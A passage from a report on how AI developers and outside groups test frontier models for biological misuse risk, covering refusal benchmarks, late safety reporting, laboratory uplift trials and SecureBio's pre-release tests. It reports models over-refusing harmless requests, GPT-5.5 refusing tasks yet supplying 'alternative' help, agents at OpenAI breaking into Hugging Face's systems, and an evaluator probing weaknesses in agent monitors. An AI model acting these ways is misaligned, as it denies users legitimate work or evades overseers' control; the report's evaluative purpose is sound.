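The middle set makes the proposal less harmful to science than a single blacklist, because research with both beneficial and harmful uses would stay in the training data and developers would control who could ask about it. Only the narrowest set would be kept out of the model entirely. It is not known whether this set matches the lists SecureBio gave developers the year before.

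Marshall and colleagues put the requests to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. Refusal rates for the 398 requests in the first two sets ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, but it also refused almost a quarter of the harmless requests, while most models answered more than 98% of them. The strictest models' mistakes were concentrated in harmless questions on sensitive subjects, so they would mainly affect people who work on or study those subjects.

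The larger gpt-oss model refused 47.1% of the requests it should have refused. This was the highest rate for any open model, above those from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, but far below the rates of the strictest closed models. The figure applies only to the version OpenAI released. OpenAI's own retraining had reduced refusals almost to zero.

Closed models can change after release. Marshall and colleagues retested four of them in July, weeks after the first run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the hazardous requests, up from 45.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter, and its handling of harmless requests hardly changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 52.3%, down from 67.2%. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot make an improvement like Google's to the copies people already have.

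BioTIER cannot show whether excluding hazardous data from training works, because it measures refusals and not knowledge. A model that had never seen the data might give a confident but useless answer, and BioTIER would count that as a failure to refuse. A developer would need a test of knowledge, such as VCT, to distinguish that model from one that could give a useful answer.

The results bear on the question OpenAI's reviewers had raised about combining models. The most permissive model, which has open weights, answered 379 of the 398 hazardous requests at least some of the time, and adding five more models brought the total to only 388. One developer's strictness therefore does little to stop someone willing to try another company's model. But Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct or complete, so the figures show how easily a person can get a reply, not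 how much it would help.

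## 2025: releases with late, thin or no biological reporting

One developer's caution protects the public less if others release comparable models without testing them. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that four of the eight developers they examined for Epoch AI had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. The four were xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some companies that had promised governments that they would report their tests did so weeks after a release or in very little detail.

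A missing report can mean that the developer never tested the model, tested it only after release, cut the testing short, or tested it properly and kept the results private. Outsiders usually see only when a report appeared and what it contained, so they can rarely tell which of these happened.

### Epoch AI's count

Ho and Berg credited a release if the developer said it had run biological evaluations and wrote at least a line or two about the method and results. This is a low bar, and it measures what developers reported rather than what they tested. xAI had written in a draft risk policy that it had "examined utilizing" four biological tests, which does not make clear whether it ran them. Pannu and colleagues had found nothing from xAI or Mistral in March 2024, so xAI's ambiguous phrase was the only visible change at either company in fifteen months.

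The developers that did report varied widely in how much they wrote about biology. Anthropic wrote several paragraphs for Claude 3 in March 2024 and more than ten pages for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI's biology section for o3 and o4-mini was much shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini, although a shorter section does not prove that the testing was shorter.

Outside evaluators had filled few of the gaps. The British and American government institutes had published results for only two named models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. UK AISI had also tested five unnamed models in May 2024. Ho and Berg noted that outside evaluators may not get the newest models before release, and that a developer may find it simpler to run tests itself. As a result, nobody outside the companies could say how o4-mini, which Ho and Berg considered about as capable as Claude Opus 4, would have done in Anthropic's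 uplift trial.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the missing card as an apparent breach of promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, and in Seoul in May 2024. At the White House, Google had agreed to report its evaluations of dangerous capabilities, as far as it could responsibly disclose them, for any major new model more powerful than the existing frontier.

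Google told Fortune on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* objected that without a model card, nobody outside Google could know whether it had done any safety evaluations.

Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, 22 days after the model's release. In it, the company promised a detailed technical report once the model family was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Google said that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

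The delay was part of a longer gap in Google's reporting. Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) quotes the critic Thomas Woodside saying that Google last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. By April 2025 those results were ten months old. Google had also just announced a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without publishing a report on it.

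Google called the March version "experimental" and tied the full report to the final release. An attacker can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, though waiting makes sense for ordinary software whose features may still change.

By mid-June, Ho and Berg had counted five biological tests in Google's reporting, two of its own and three from outside. Google published its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in late June. It relied on a qualitative assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and concluded that the model had not reached the company's critical capability level for them.

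The dispute continued after the report came out. In August, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule. They also asked it to name every outside tester and give the exact dates of testing.

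Google replied that UK AISI and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. It had not answered when Nolan and Kahn asked the same question in April. In the statement Nolan quotes, Google gave no dates or results and did not mention biology.

If Google's account is accurate, it tested the model on time but reported late. That broke the spirit of its promises to governments, but biosecurity organizations had warned about a different failing. The Johns Hopkins center had asked for outside testing to be a condition of release, and publishing the model card on release day would not have met that request.

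### GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Grok 4

In early 2025, OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report for it. The company said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks.

This argument has some merit. The White House commitments covered only models beyond the existing frontier, and OpenAI published biological results for o3 and o4-mini the same month. If a company's strongest model falls below a threshold, a weaker one probably does too.

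But a model can be weaker on many benchmarks without being weaker in biology. OpenAI already had several biological question sets it could easily have run, and the size-based rule that Soice and colleagues proposed in 2023 made no exception for models behind the frontier. It is not known whether OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 for biological risk and kept the results private, or did not test it.

Meta published a card for Llama 4, but Nolan found it about as brief as Google's. Ho and Berg report that Meta said it had run tests, including red-teaming, for chemical, biological and other weapons risks, but gave no details. Readers therefore had to trust Meta's judgement about a model with open weights.

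xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card, although it had committed in its safety policy to share evaluation results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cite this as an example of a company not following through on a written promise. The card came out in August, with a description of xAI's filters. It is not known why it was late.

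xAI also finalized its safety policy that August. Stelling and colleagues report that the company removed specific capability thresholds that had been in the February draft, and that Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's limits. They make no such claim about biology. Still, a company that drops a limit after releasing a model that exceeds it makes its remaining limits harder to trust, whatever its reasons.

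| Model | Release | Safety report | What is known about biological testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025; fuller report in late June | Google says it tested the model before release |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | OpenAI declined to publish one | Not known whether OpenAI ran any tests |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Brief card | Meta says it ran tests but gave no details |
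| Grok 4 | July 2025 | August 2025 | Not known when xAI ran its tests |

### How long outsiders had to test

None of these four cases shows that a company shortened its biological testing. To establish that, outsiders would need to know how long testers had with the new model and how long they had with an earlier, comparable one.

*Gemini* (2023) reports that outside groups had access to a December 2023 version of Gemini Ultra "over a number of weeks" and that the risks they examined included biological ones. The groups designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently of Google. They did most of their testing with the safety filters on, which shows what an ordinary user could get but may understate what the model could produce without them. It is not known how long UK AISI or anyone else had with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is unclear whether outside testers got less time than before.

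The clearest figures for 2025 are for ChatGPT agent, which specialists probed for roughly three to ten hours, compared with 10 to 40 hours per expert for GPT-4. The GPT-4 experts were exploring an unfamiliar kind of system, and SecureBio also tested the agent separately, so the lower figure may not mean that testing was cut. The figures also leave out how many days testers had, which affects whether they could follow up surprising answers and whether the developer could fix problems before release.

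Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that rely on private information, usually through contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A company could therefore give testers too little time without leaving public evidence. One of the few time limits on record is the 14 business days OpenAI allowed for changes in the gpt-oss review.

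### What companies withheld about the tests they ran

A report published on time can still omit what readers need to judge the tests. As Ho and Berg pointed out, most developers published no pass marks for their biological tests, and Anthropic published some but withheld the rubric that experts used to score plans in its uplift trial. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini described red-teaming for biological risk but did not make clear whether the testers were experts.

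The usual defence for omitting such details is that they could help an attacker. This does not explain every omission Ho and Berg found, and it is a stronger defence for some details than others.

The case against publishing is strongest for scoring rubrics. A rubric for a plan to obtain a biological weapon lists what a good plan contains, so publishing it would help attackers write one.

Withholding pass marks is much harder to defend. If a company says it will treat a model as dangerous when the model answers 60% of a private test correctly, an attacker learns nothing about biology, but outsiders could check whether the company followed its own rule. METR could not do this for gpt-oss because OpenAI had not disclosed its thresholds.

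Testers may have good reasons to stay anonymous, since people who know about dangerous pathogens could become targets for harassment or recruitment. A company can withhold their names and still state their qualifications, their employers and whether it paid them. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether experienced virologists spent a week on the testing or generalists spent an afternoon.

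Ho and Berg also want companies to say how hard they tried to bring out a model's full ability. Some of those details could be hazardous, since full instructions for removing a model's refusals might help an attacker. But a company can safely say whether the testers used a version that refused dangerous questions. Those refusals could lower the model's score.

Full reports by outside testers probably contain both hazardous and harmless material. If a developer publishes only a summary, readers cannot tell whether it has softened or left out an unwelcome finding. Brundage and colleagues agree that many safety details are legitimately confidential, and conclude that independent auditors should see them and publish their own findings. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI companies and could gain business from this proposal. The proposal would still answer the information-hazard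 defence, because auditors could check a rubric without publishing it.

Ho and Berg note that developers could also have a commercial incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, because a worrying result can lead to extra safeguards and delays. They give this as a reason to trust outside evaluators more, and do not claim to have caught a company hiding a result.

### What companies promised about outside testing

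In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, published scores for the safety policies of twelve developers. They scored each policy on 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). They gave lower marks for wording such as "may" than for firm commitments. Two researchers first scored the policies, and two others reviewed the scores.

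The median total was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could have made up much of the shortfall with practices already in use. The table gives the scores of five leading developers from a 2026 revision of the study, including their scores on the criteria most relevant to outside testing.

| Developer | Total | Outsiders repeat capability tests | Outsiders verify misuse safeguards | External audits |
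|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Anthropic scored high on audits because it committed to outside reviews about once a year, which check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it judged the risk correctly. All twelve companies scored zero on promising that outside evaluators could write their reports without interference. Google DeepMind's policy also didn't commit it to publishing its evaluation results, so the company could release Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and still comply.

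xAI's commitments became weaker during 2025. In the February draft, it had promised to have external red teams test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted copies of what it publishes. Reading an unredacted report is no substitute for testing the model.

The totals are a poor guide to outside testing because they cover so much else. Having outsiders repeat capability tests counts for 15% of one group of criteria, which counts for 40% of a category, which counts for half of one of four equally weighted dimensions. A company that went from no commitment to a perfect one would therefore raise its total by only 0.75 percentage points (0.15 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0075).

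The scores also measure what companies wrote, not what they did or how well they did it. xAI earned credit for publishing one of the most concrete accounts of how someone might misuse AI to build a biological weapon, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card. Google DeepMind scored slightly below Meta, although it reported more about its biological tests. Two other ratings that considered practice ranked Google DeepMind higher. The researchers also disclosed that SaferAI had a conflict of interest because it had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

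Written commitments may matter more in future because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety policy. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation, and it is harder to catch a company breaking a vague promise than a specific one. The law could therefore encourage developers either to keep their promises or to make fewer of them.

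### Who has published biological tests since

Google supplied the missing biological reporting for Gemini 2.5 Pro within about three months, and reported on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. OpenAI published biological results for ChatGPT agent that July and for gpt-oss in August, but these do not cover GPT-4.1.

By the end of 2025, xAI and Meta were citing SecureBio's tests, according to Mueller and Donoughe, though not necessarily with scores.

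Less is known about the other three developers in Epoch AI's count, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, but when Stelling and colleagues revised their study in 2026, it had still not published the safety policy it had promised. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published policies either, but neither had signed the commitments. It is not known whether any of the three had published its own biological tests by late 2026.

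Other organizations, including OpenAI and SecureBio, have tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Open weights made this easier because outsiders did not need the developers' permission, but they could start testing only after release.

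## 2026: laboratory trials and independently published assessments

In December 2023, Casagrande told the Senate forum that nobody had run a controlled experiment large enough to determine how much language models help people misuse biology. The planning trials published soon afterwards were small and involved no laboratory work. In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reported the first large trial of novices doing laboratory work. That April, SecureBio tested an unreleased OpenAI model and later published the findings itself, which outside testers had seldom been free to do.

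### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Most of the trial's authors work at Active Site, an organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Between June and August 2025, they let 153 people use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

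The five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine them into something dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff taught them laboratory safety and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, but provided no technical help.

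The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

The group with language models did better on other measures. Its success rate was higher on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed the step in 21 of the 22 cases. Models seem to have helped people start the tasks and make more progress, but not to have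 helped many more of them finish.

Participants with and without access to language models rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think less of them, while those without grew more convinced that a model would have helped. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

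### What the trial can rule out

So few people finished that the main result is very uncertain. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Language models could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

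The researchers had expected the tasks to be much easier. They sized the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without language models and 40.4% with them, a gain of 21.6 percentage points. The results rule out a gain that large, since a standard calculation from the published counts puts the upper end of the 95% interval at about 7 points. A 7-point gain would involve only a small share of novices, but if only one novice in 15 can do the work unaided, it would roughly double the number who can.

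Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This is the best available estimate of the effect, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one.

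Unlike a real attacker, participants in the trial also did not have to find premises, buy equipment or join the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, could not study outside the sessions, and had little practice in getting good answers from a model. Ho and Berg had foreseen both kinds of limitation. Hong and colleagues say their result should not serve as an estimate of the worst case.

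Developers paid for part of this research through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which funded the trial with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one seat on an advisory board that commented on the design and authorized publication. According to Hong and colleagues, funders had no authority over the design. The Forum's members would benefit from a finding that their models are harmless, but a funder had little room to influence the result because the researchers registered their main measure beforehand, had an independent statistician assign the groups, and published their analysis code.

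Many parties to the earlier debate helped with the trial. The acknowledgements list staff of SecureBio, RAND, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon who helped design or run it. The Anthropic staff include Anjali Gopal, who led the Llama 2 experiment that critics had faulted for having no internet-only group.

### A smaller laboratory study and a larger effect on screen

Two other studies appeared within about two months of this one. The smaller came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that was developing a laboratory evaluation with OpenAI in 2024. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both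 the internet and OpenAI's o1.

Three of the five people with o1 completed the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group had succeeded. The paper reports three for the internet group, but the successes it describes across both attempts add up to two. Specialists helped participants who got stuck, so the results do not show what either group could have done alone.

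This pilot is useful mainly for what the researchers observed. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could respond to video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-based o1 seemed to solve that problem, but some participants said its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should focus on how a model helps or fails to help, because people and laboratories vary too much for tests of statistical significance to be worthwhile.

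The Boston-area trial partly supports them, since even 153 people were too few for a statistically significant result. But a developer deciding whether a model is safe needs to know how large the effect could be, and detailed observation of ten people cannot provide an upper limit.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio, found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and computer-based tasks, including SecureBio's VCT, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They reported that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

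On VCT, novices averaged 27.7% with language models and 5.1% without, while expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models usually scored even higher when they answered alone, which suggests that the novices often failed to get the models' best answers or did not trust those answers when they got them.

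| Study | Participants | What they did | With language models | With the internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, December 2025 | 10 laboratory employees | One common bench procedure | 3 of 5 succeeded at first attempt | 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | Three core bench tasks | 5.2% completed all three | 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 novices | Questions and tasks on a computer | About 17% accuracy | About 5% |

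### Why novices did so much better on screen

Newer models did not cause the difference, since participants in both February studies used mid-2025 models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

A more likely reason is that a novice at a computer can submit the model's answers. If o3 can answer a virology question, a person who copies its answer scores as well as o3. But a novice growing cells in a laboratory, even with perfect instructions, still has to notice when something looks wrong, describe it to the model and fix it by hand.

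The questions also made the task easier for novices, because an expert had written each one and included the right technical terms and the facts that mattered. In the laboratory, participants had to work out for themselves what to ask, and they had less chance of spotting a bad answer. The same models that helped novices outscore virologists on VCT did not measurably increase the number who could finish the core laboratory work. This is a reason for caution about question sets in general, because developers had relied on VCT and similar tests as their most regular measure of biological risk.

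Anthropic's experiments fit this pattern. Its planning trial had shown a clear gain with Claude Opus 4, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a comparison of uplift studies, also lists a 1.70-fold gain with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's small laboratory pilot, however, had found no benefit.

In a long on-screen virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the main scientific paper they would need. Novices without language models scored 58.2% and those with them 53.4%, a difference too small to mean much. This suggests that elsewhere, much of the models' benefit may have come from helping novices find the right source. It is only a hint, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the exercise's instructions.

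Zhang and colleagues also drew a conclusion about safeguards that goes further than their evidence. They report that 89.6% of participants with language models had little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, but they measured only whether participants gave any sign of difficulty. Many of the questions concern ordinary research methods that a developer would want its model to explain. The figure shows that safeguards rarely interfered with this kind of work, not that they would fail against someone who openly asked for help with a weapon.

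The researchers suggested that a plausible but wrong answer might deter an attacker better than a refusal, because an attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere. That may be true, but a model cannot reliably distinguish an attacker from a vaccine researcher, who would also waste months on the wrong answer.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, described the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed and noted that the effect may depend on how much the user already knows. Half of the participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues came from biological fields, but they had little or no laboratory experience. None of the three studies measured how much a model helps fully trained scientists.

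### Whether developers changed course

It is not known whether any developer changed a threshold or a safeguard because of these studies. The two companies with the most detailed biological policies did not relax their safeguards afterwards. In June 2026, Anthropic based its broad filter for Claude Fable 5 on its own tests of that model. In July, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smallest and cheapest, as "High" in biology and chemistry.

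Both companies had good reason not to be reassured by the laboratory trial, because the models it tested were several generations old by the time the results came out, nearly eight months after the first session. Such a trial takes too long to help a company decide whether to release its next model, but repeating it with newer models could show how far the faster tests are from real laboratory work. By late 2026 the trial by Hong and colleagues was still the only one of its size on public record.

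### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. OpenAI gave it two versions of the unreleased model and switched off the filters that block biological content. SecureBio tested the model with its own question sets, tasks for AI agents and open-ended conversation, then published a report.

On VCT the newer version scored 52.0%, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. It beat every virologist who had taken the test, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. It also outscored all the experts on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and of especially worrying human pathogens. These scores are good evidence of what the model knows, but the laboratory trial made it harder to treat them as a measure of what a beginner could do with the model.

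The agent tests were less conclusive because GPT-5.5 often refused the tasks. One set, ABLE, has nine tasks that use specialized biological software and follow the design of a protein from planning to final selection. GPT-5.5 refused most of them so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining attempts. When it did not refuse, it performed about as well as other leading models.

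The model often helped even after refusing. In the planning task, it declined in every run, then frequently researched an "alternative" that met many of the original aims. In another set, it partly or fully refused 23% of attempts at a task about defeating the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. A developer that counts refusals without reading what follows them would overestimate how safe such a model is.

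Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions. They found that the model would discuss sensitive subjects in general terms but usually stopped short of practical detail, which they thought probably made it less useful to novices. Experienced people might still benefit, because they can fill in the practical detail themselves and may mainly want help choosing a direction. When one of the scientists described a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a study the scientist's colleagues had gone on to do but had not yet published. The model also misread a paper and defended its misreading until someone pointed out the mistake.

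SecureBio sometimes weakened the refusals but did not systematically test how well they would withstand a determined user, so it said it was uncertain whether the safeguards were robust. It also tested with the content filters off, so it could not have assessed the complete system that the public would use.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date. This is compatible with SecureBio's findings, since safeguards can be the strongest so far and still fail against a skilled attacker, but someone who read only OpenAI's summary would be more confident in them. The card's biology chapter has a section on SecureBio's evaluation and another on CAISI's. The table of contents shows both starting on the same page, so the section on SecureBio's work is less than a page long. SecureBio's own report includes the refusal rates, the scientists'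 experience and the tests it did not do.

### A better look at GPT-5.6 Sol

Two months later, SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organizations on June 26. The content filters were off again. SecureBio also had a "railfree" version, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse. SecureBio had used a comparable version of ChatGPT agent in 2025 but does not report having one for GPT-5.5.

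The extra access let SecureBio measure an ability that refusals would otherwise have hidden. The version that OpenAI intended to launch refused the task about DNA suppliers' checks outright. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the railfree version achieved the highest score yet on it, usually by a known method that would be inconvenient to use in practice. That ability matters if someone later removes the refusals or steals the model.

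The launch version scored 68% on World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio reported that this was about nine percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's score, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. In April, however, SecureBio had reported 53.2% for the version of GPT-5.5 it tested. OpenAI may have improved the model before release, or the settings may have differed. Either way, a pre-release score may not exactly describe the model the public receives.

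SecureBio's specialists judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with work that could be misused, although the model still needed a person's judgement. They did not run a trial to measure this, so it is an expert opinion.

After the limited release, SecureBio also tested the safeguards with BioTIER, its set of requests graded by hazard. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of safe requests and refused 66% of high-risk ones, compared with more than 90% for the best models. OpenAI called these safeguards its most robust yet. It had added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. It had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

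OpenAI's search measured how hard it is to make the model break OpenAI's rules, while SecureBio's BioTIER measured whether those rules match SecureBio's view of what a model should refuse. A company that perfectly enforced a permissive rule could therefore still score badly on BioTIER. If SecureBio had not published its own figures, readers would know only OpenAI's side of this disagreement.

In August, OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. It again classified both as "High" in biology and kept the same safeguards. It is not known whether SecureBio or any other biosecurity organization tested the updates.

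### The terms on which SecureBio works

These reports follow SecureBio's published rules, which expand on AEF-1, a standard for outside assessments. AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators that includes SecureBio. SecureBio helped write the standard and judges its own compliance, so the rules are a public promise and don't provide an independent check.

SecureBio asks a developer for a version of its model close to the one it plans to release and another without filters or safety training, but does not insist on getting both. If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited, it says so in the public report. It also discloses whether the developer paid for the assessment. The developer has no control over SecureBio's methods or conclusions.

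SecureBio shows its report to the developer before publishing. The developer may point out confidential business information for removal, but may not remove results for being embarrassing. SecureBio also withholds biological details that could help an attacker, and states whether any cut affects its conclusions. These terms answer part of the objection to developers' own summaries of outside tests. They also give SecureBio considerably more freedom than METR had in its 2025 review of gpt-oss, when OpenAI had to approve METR's account before it was published.

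SecureBio keeps some questions from each test to itself. If a model scored 60% on the questions SecureBio uses with developers but 45% on equally difficult ones no outsider had seen, the gap would suggest that the first set had leaked into the model's training. SecureBio also forbids companies from training on its tests, withholds the answers to its private tests, and reports only overall scores so that companies cannot work on individual questions.

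SecureBio has left itself some discretion over whether to publish. It promises its own report when disclosure is "appropriate" and says it will continue to publish when that is necessary and helpful. A developer could also refuse it access. Both of its 2026 reports of this kind cover OpenAI models, and it is not known whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI have accepted the same terms for an unreleased model.

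SecureBio depends less on developers when it tests models that are already public. It has put all its scores on a public dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years. SecureBio runs every model with the same settings, so readers can compare companies whose own reports use different versions of the same test. But the dashboard covers only released models, so its scores come too late to justify delaying their release.

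### Outside testing in the companies' policies

Developers' written policies still leave them free to decide when to bring in outsiders. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. Version 3.1, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), has outside parties take part in evaluations of a model's capabilities "as appropriate". Google DeepMind's policy uses the same words, and OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". This wording would not have stopped the companies from releasing a model that no outside biologist had examined. It falls short of the Johns Hopkins center's 2023 advice in the same way as the Frontier Model Forum's guidance.

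Governments have begun to ask for more outside review of AI companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company follows the law's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, so a company could pass without any biologist having tested its models.

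### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to host embedded evaluators, independent assessors who would have much the same access as employees to a company's systems, staff and documents. Amodei said Anthropic's arrangement would be ongoing and would give evaluators company laptops and desks in its offices.

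As Charnock and colleagues describe them, neither promise mentions biosecurity specialists. The experience behind the idea also comes from outside biosecurity. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, but they could not question the model involved.

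Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators cover at least three subjects: how a company monitors its internal agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models behave as intended. Misuse of biology by outside customers appears only in an appendix of further possibilities, where the authors suggest that a company might allow evaluators deeper access to a model's dangerous capabilities if they worked on its premises.

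The choice is understandable. The recent incidents involved agents that escaped control inside the companies, and outsiders have no other way to inspect those systems. SecureBio, by contrast, can test a model's biological knowledge from its own offices. But answering some of the open questions about biology also requires access inside the companies. A biosecurity specialist with an employee's access could check whether OpenAI had kept to the undisclosed biology thresholds it mentioned to METR in 2025. The specialist could also read the rubrics too hazardous to publish and see what happens after a filter flags a suspicious user.

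Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months, and would let the company remove sensitive information but not criticism. SecureBio already works under a similar rule. The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them, so SecureBio's membership could help it become an embedded evaluator. It is not known whether Anthropic or OpenAI has since offered embedded access to SecureBio or any other biosecurity organization.
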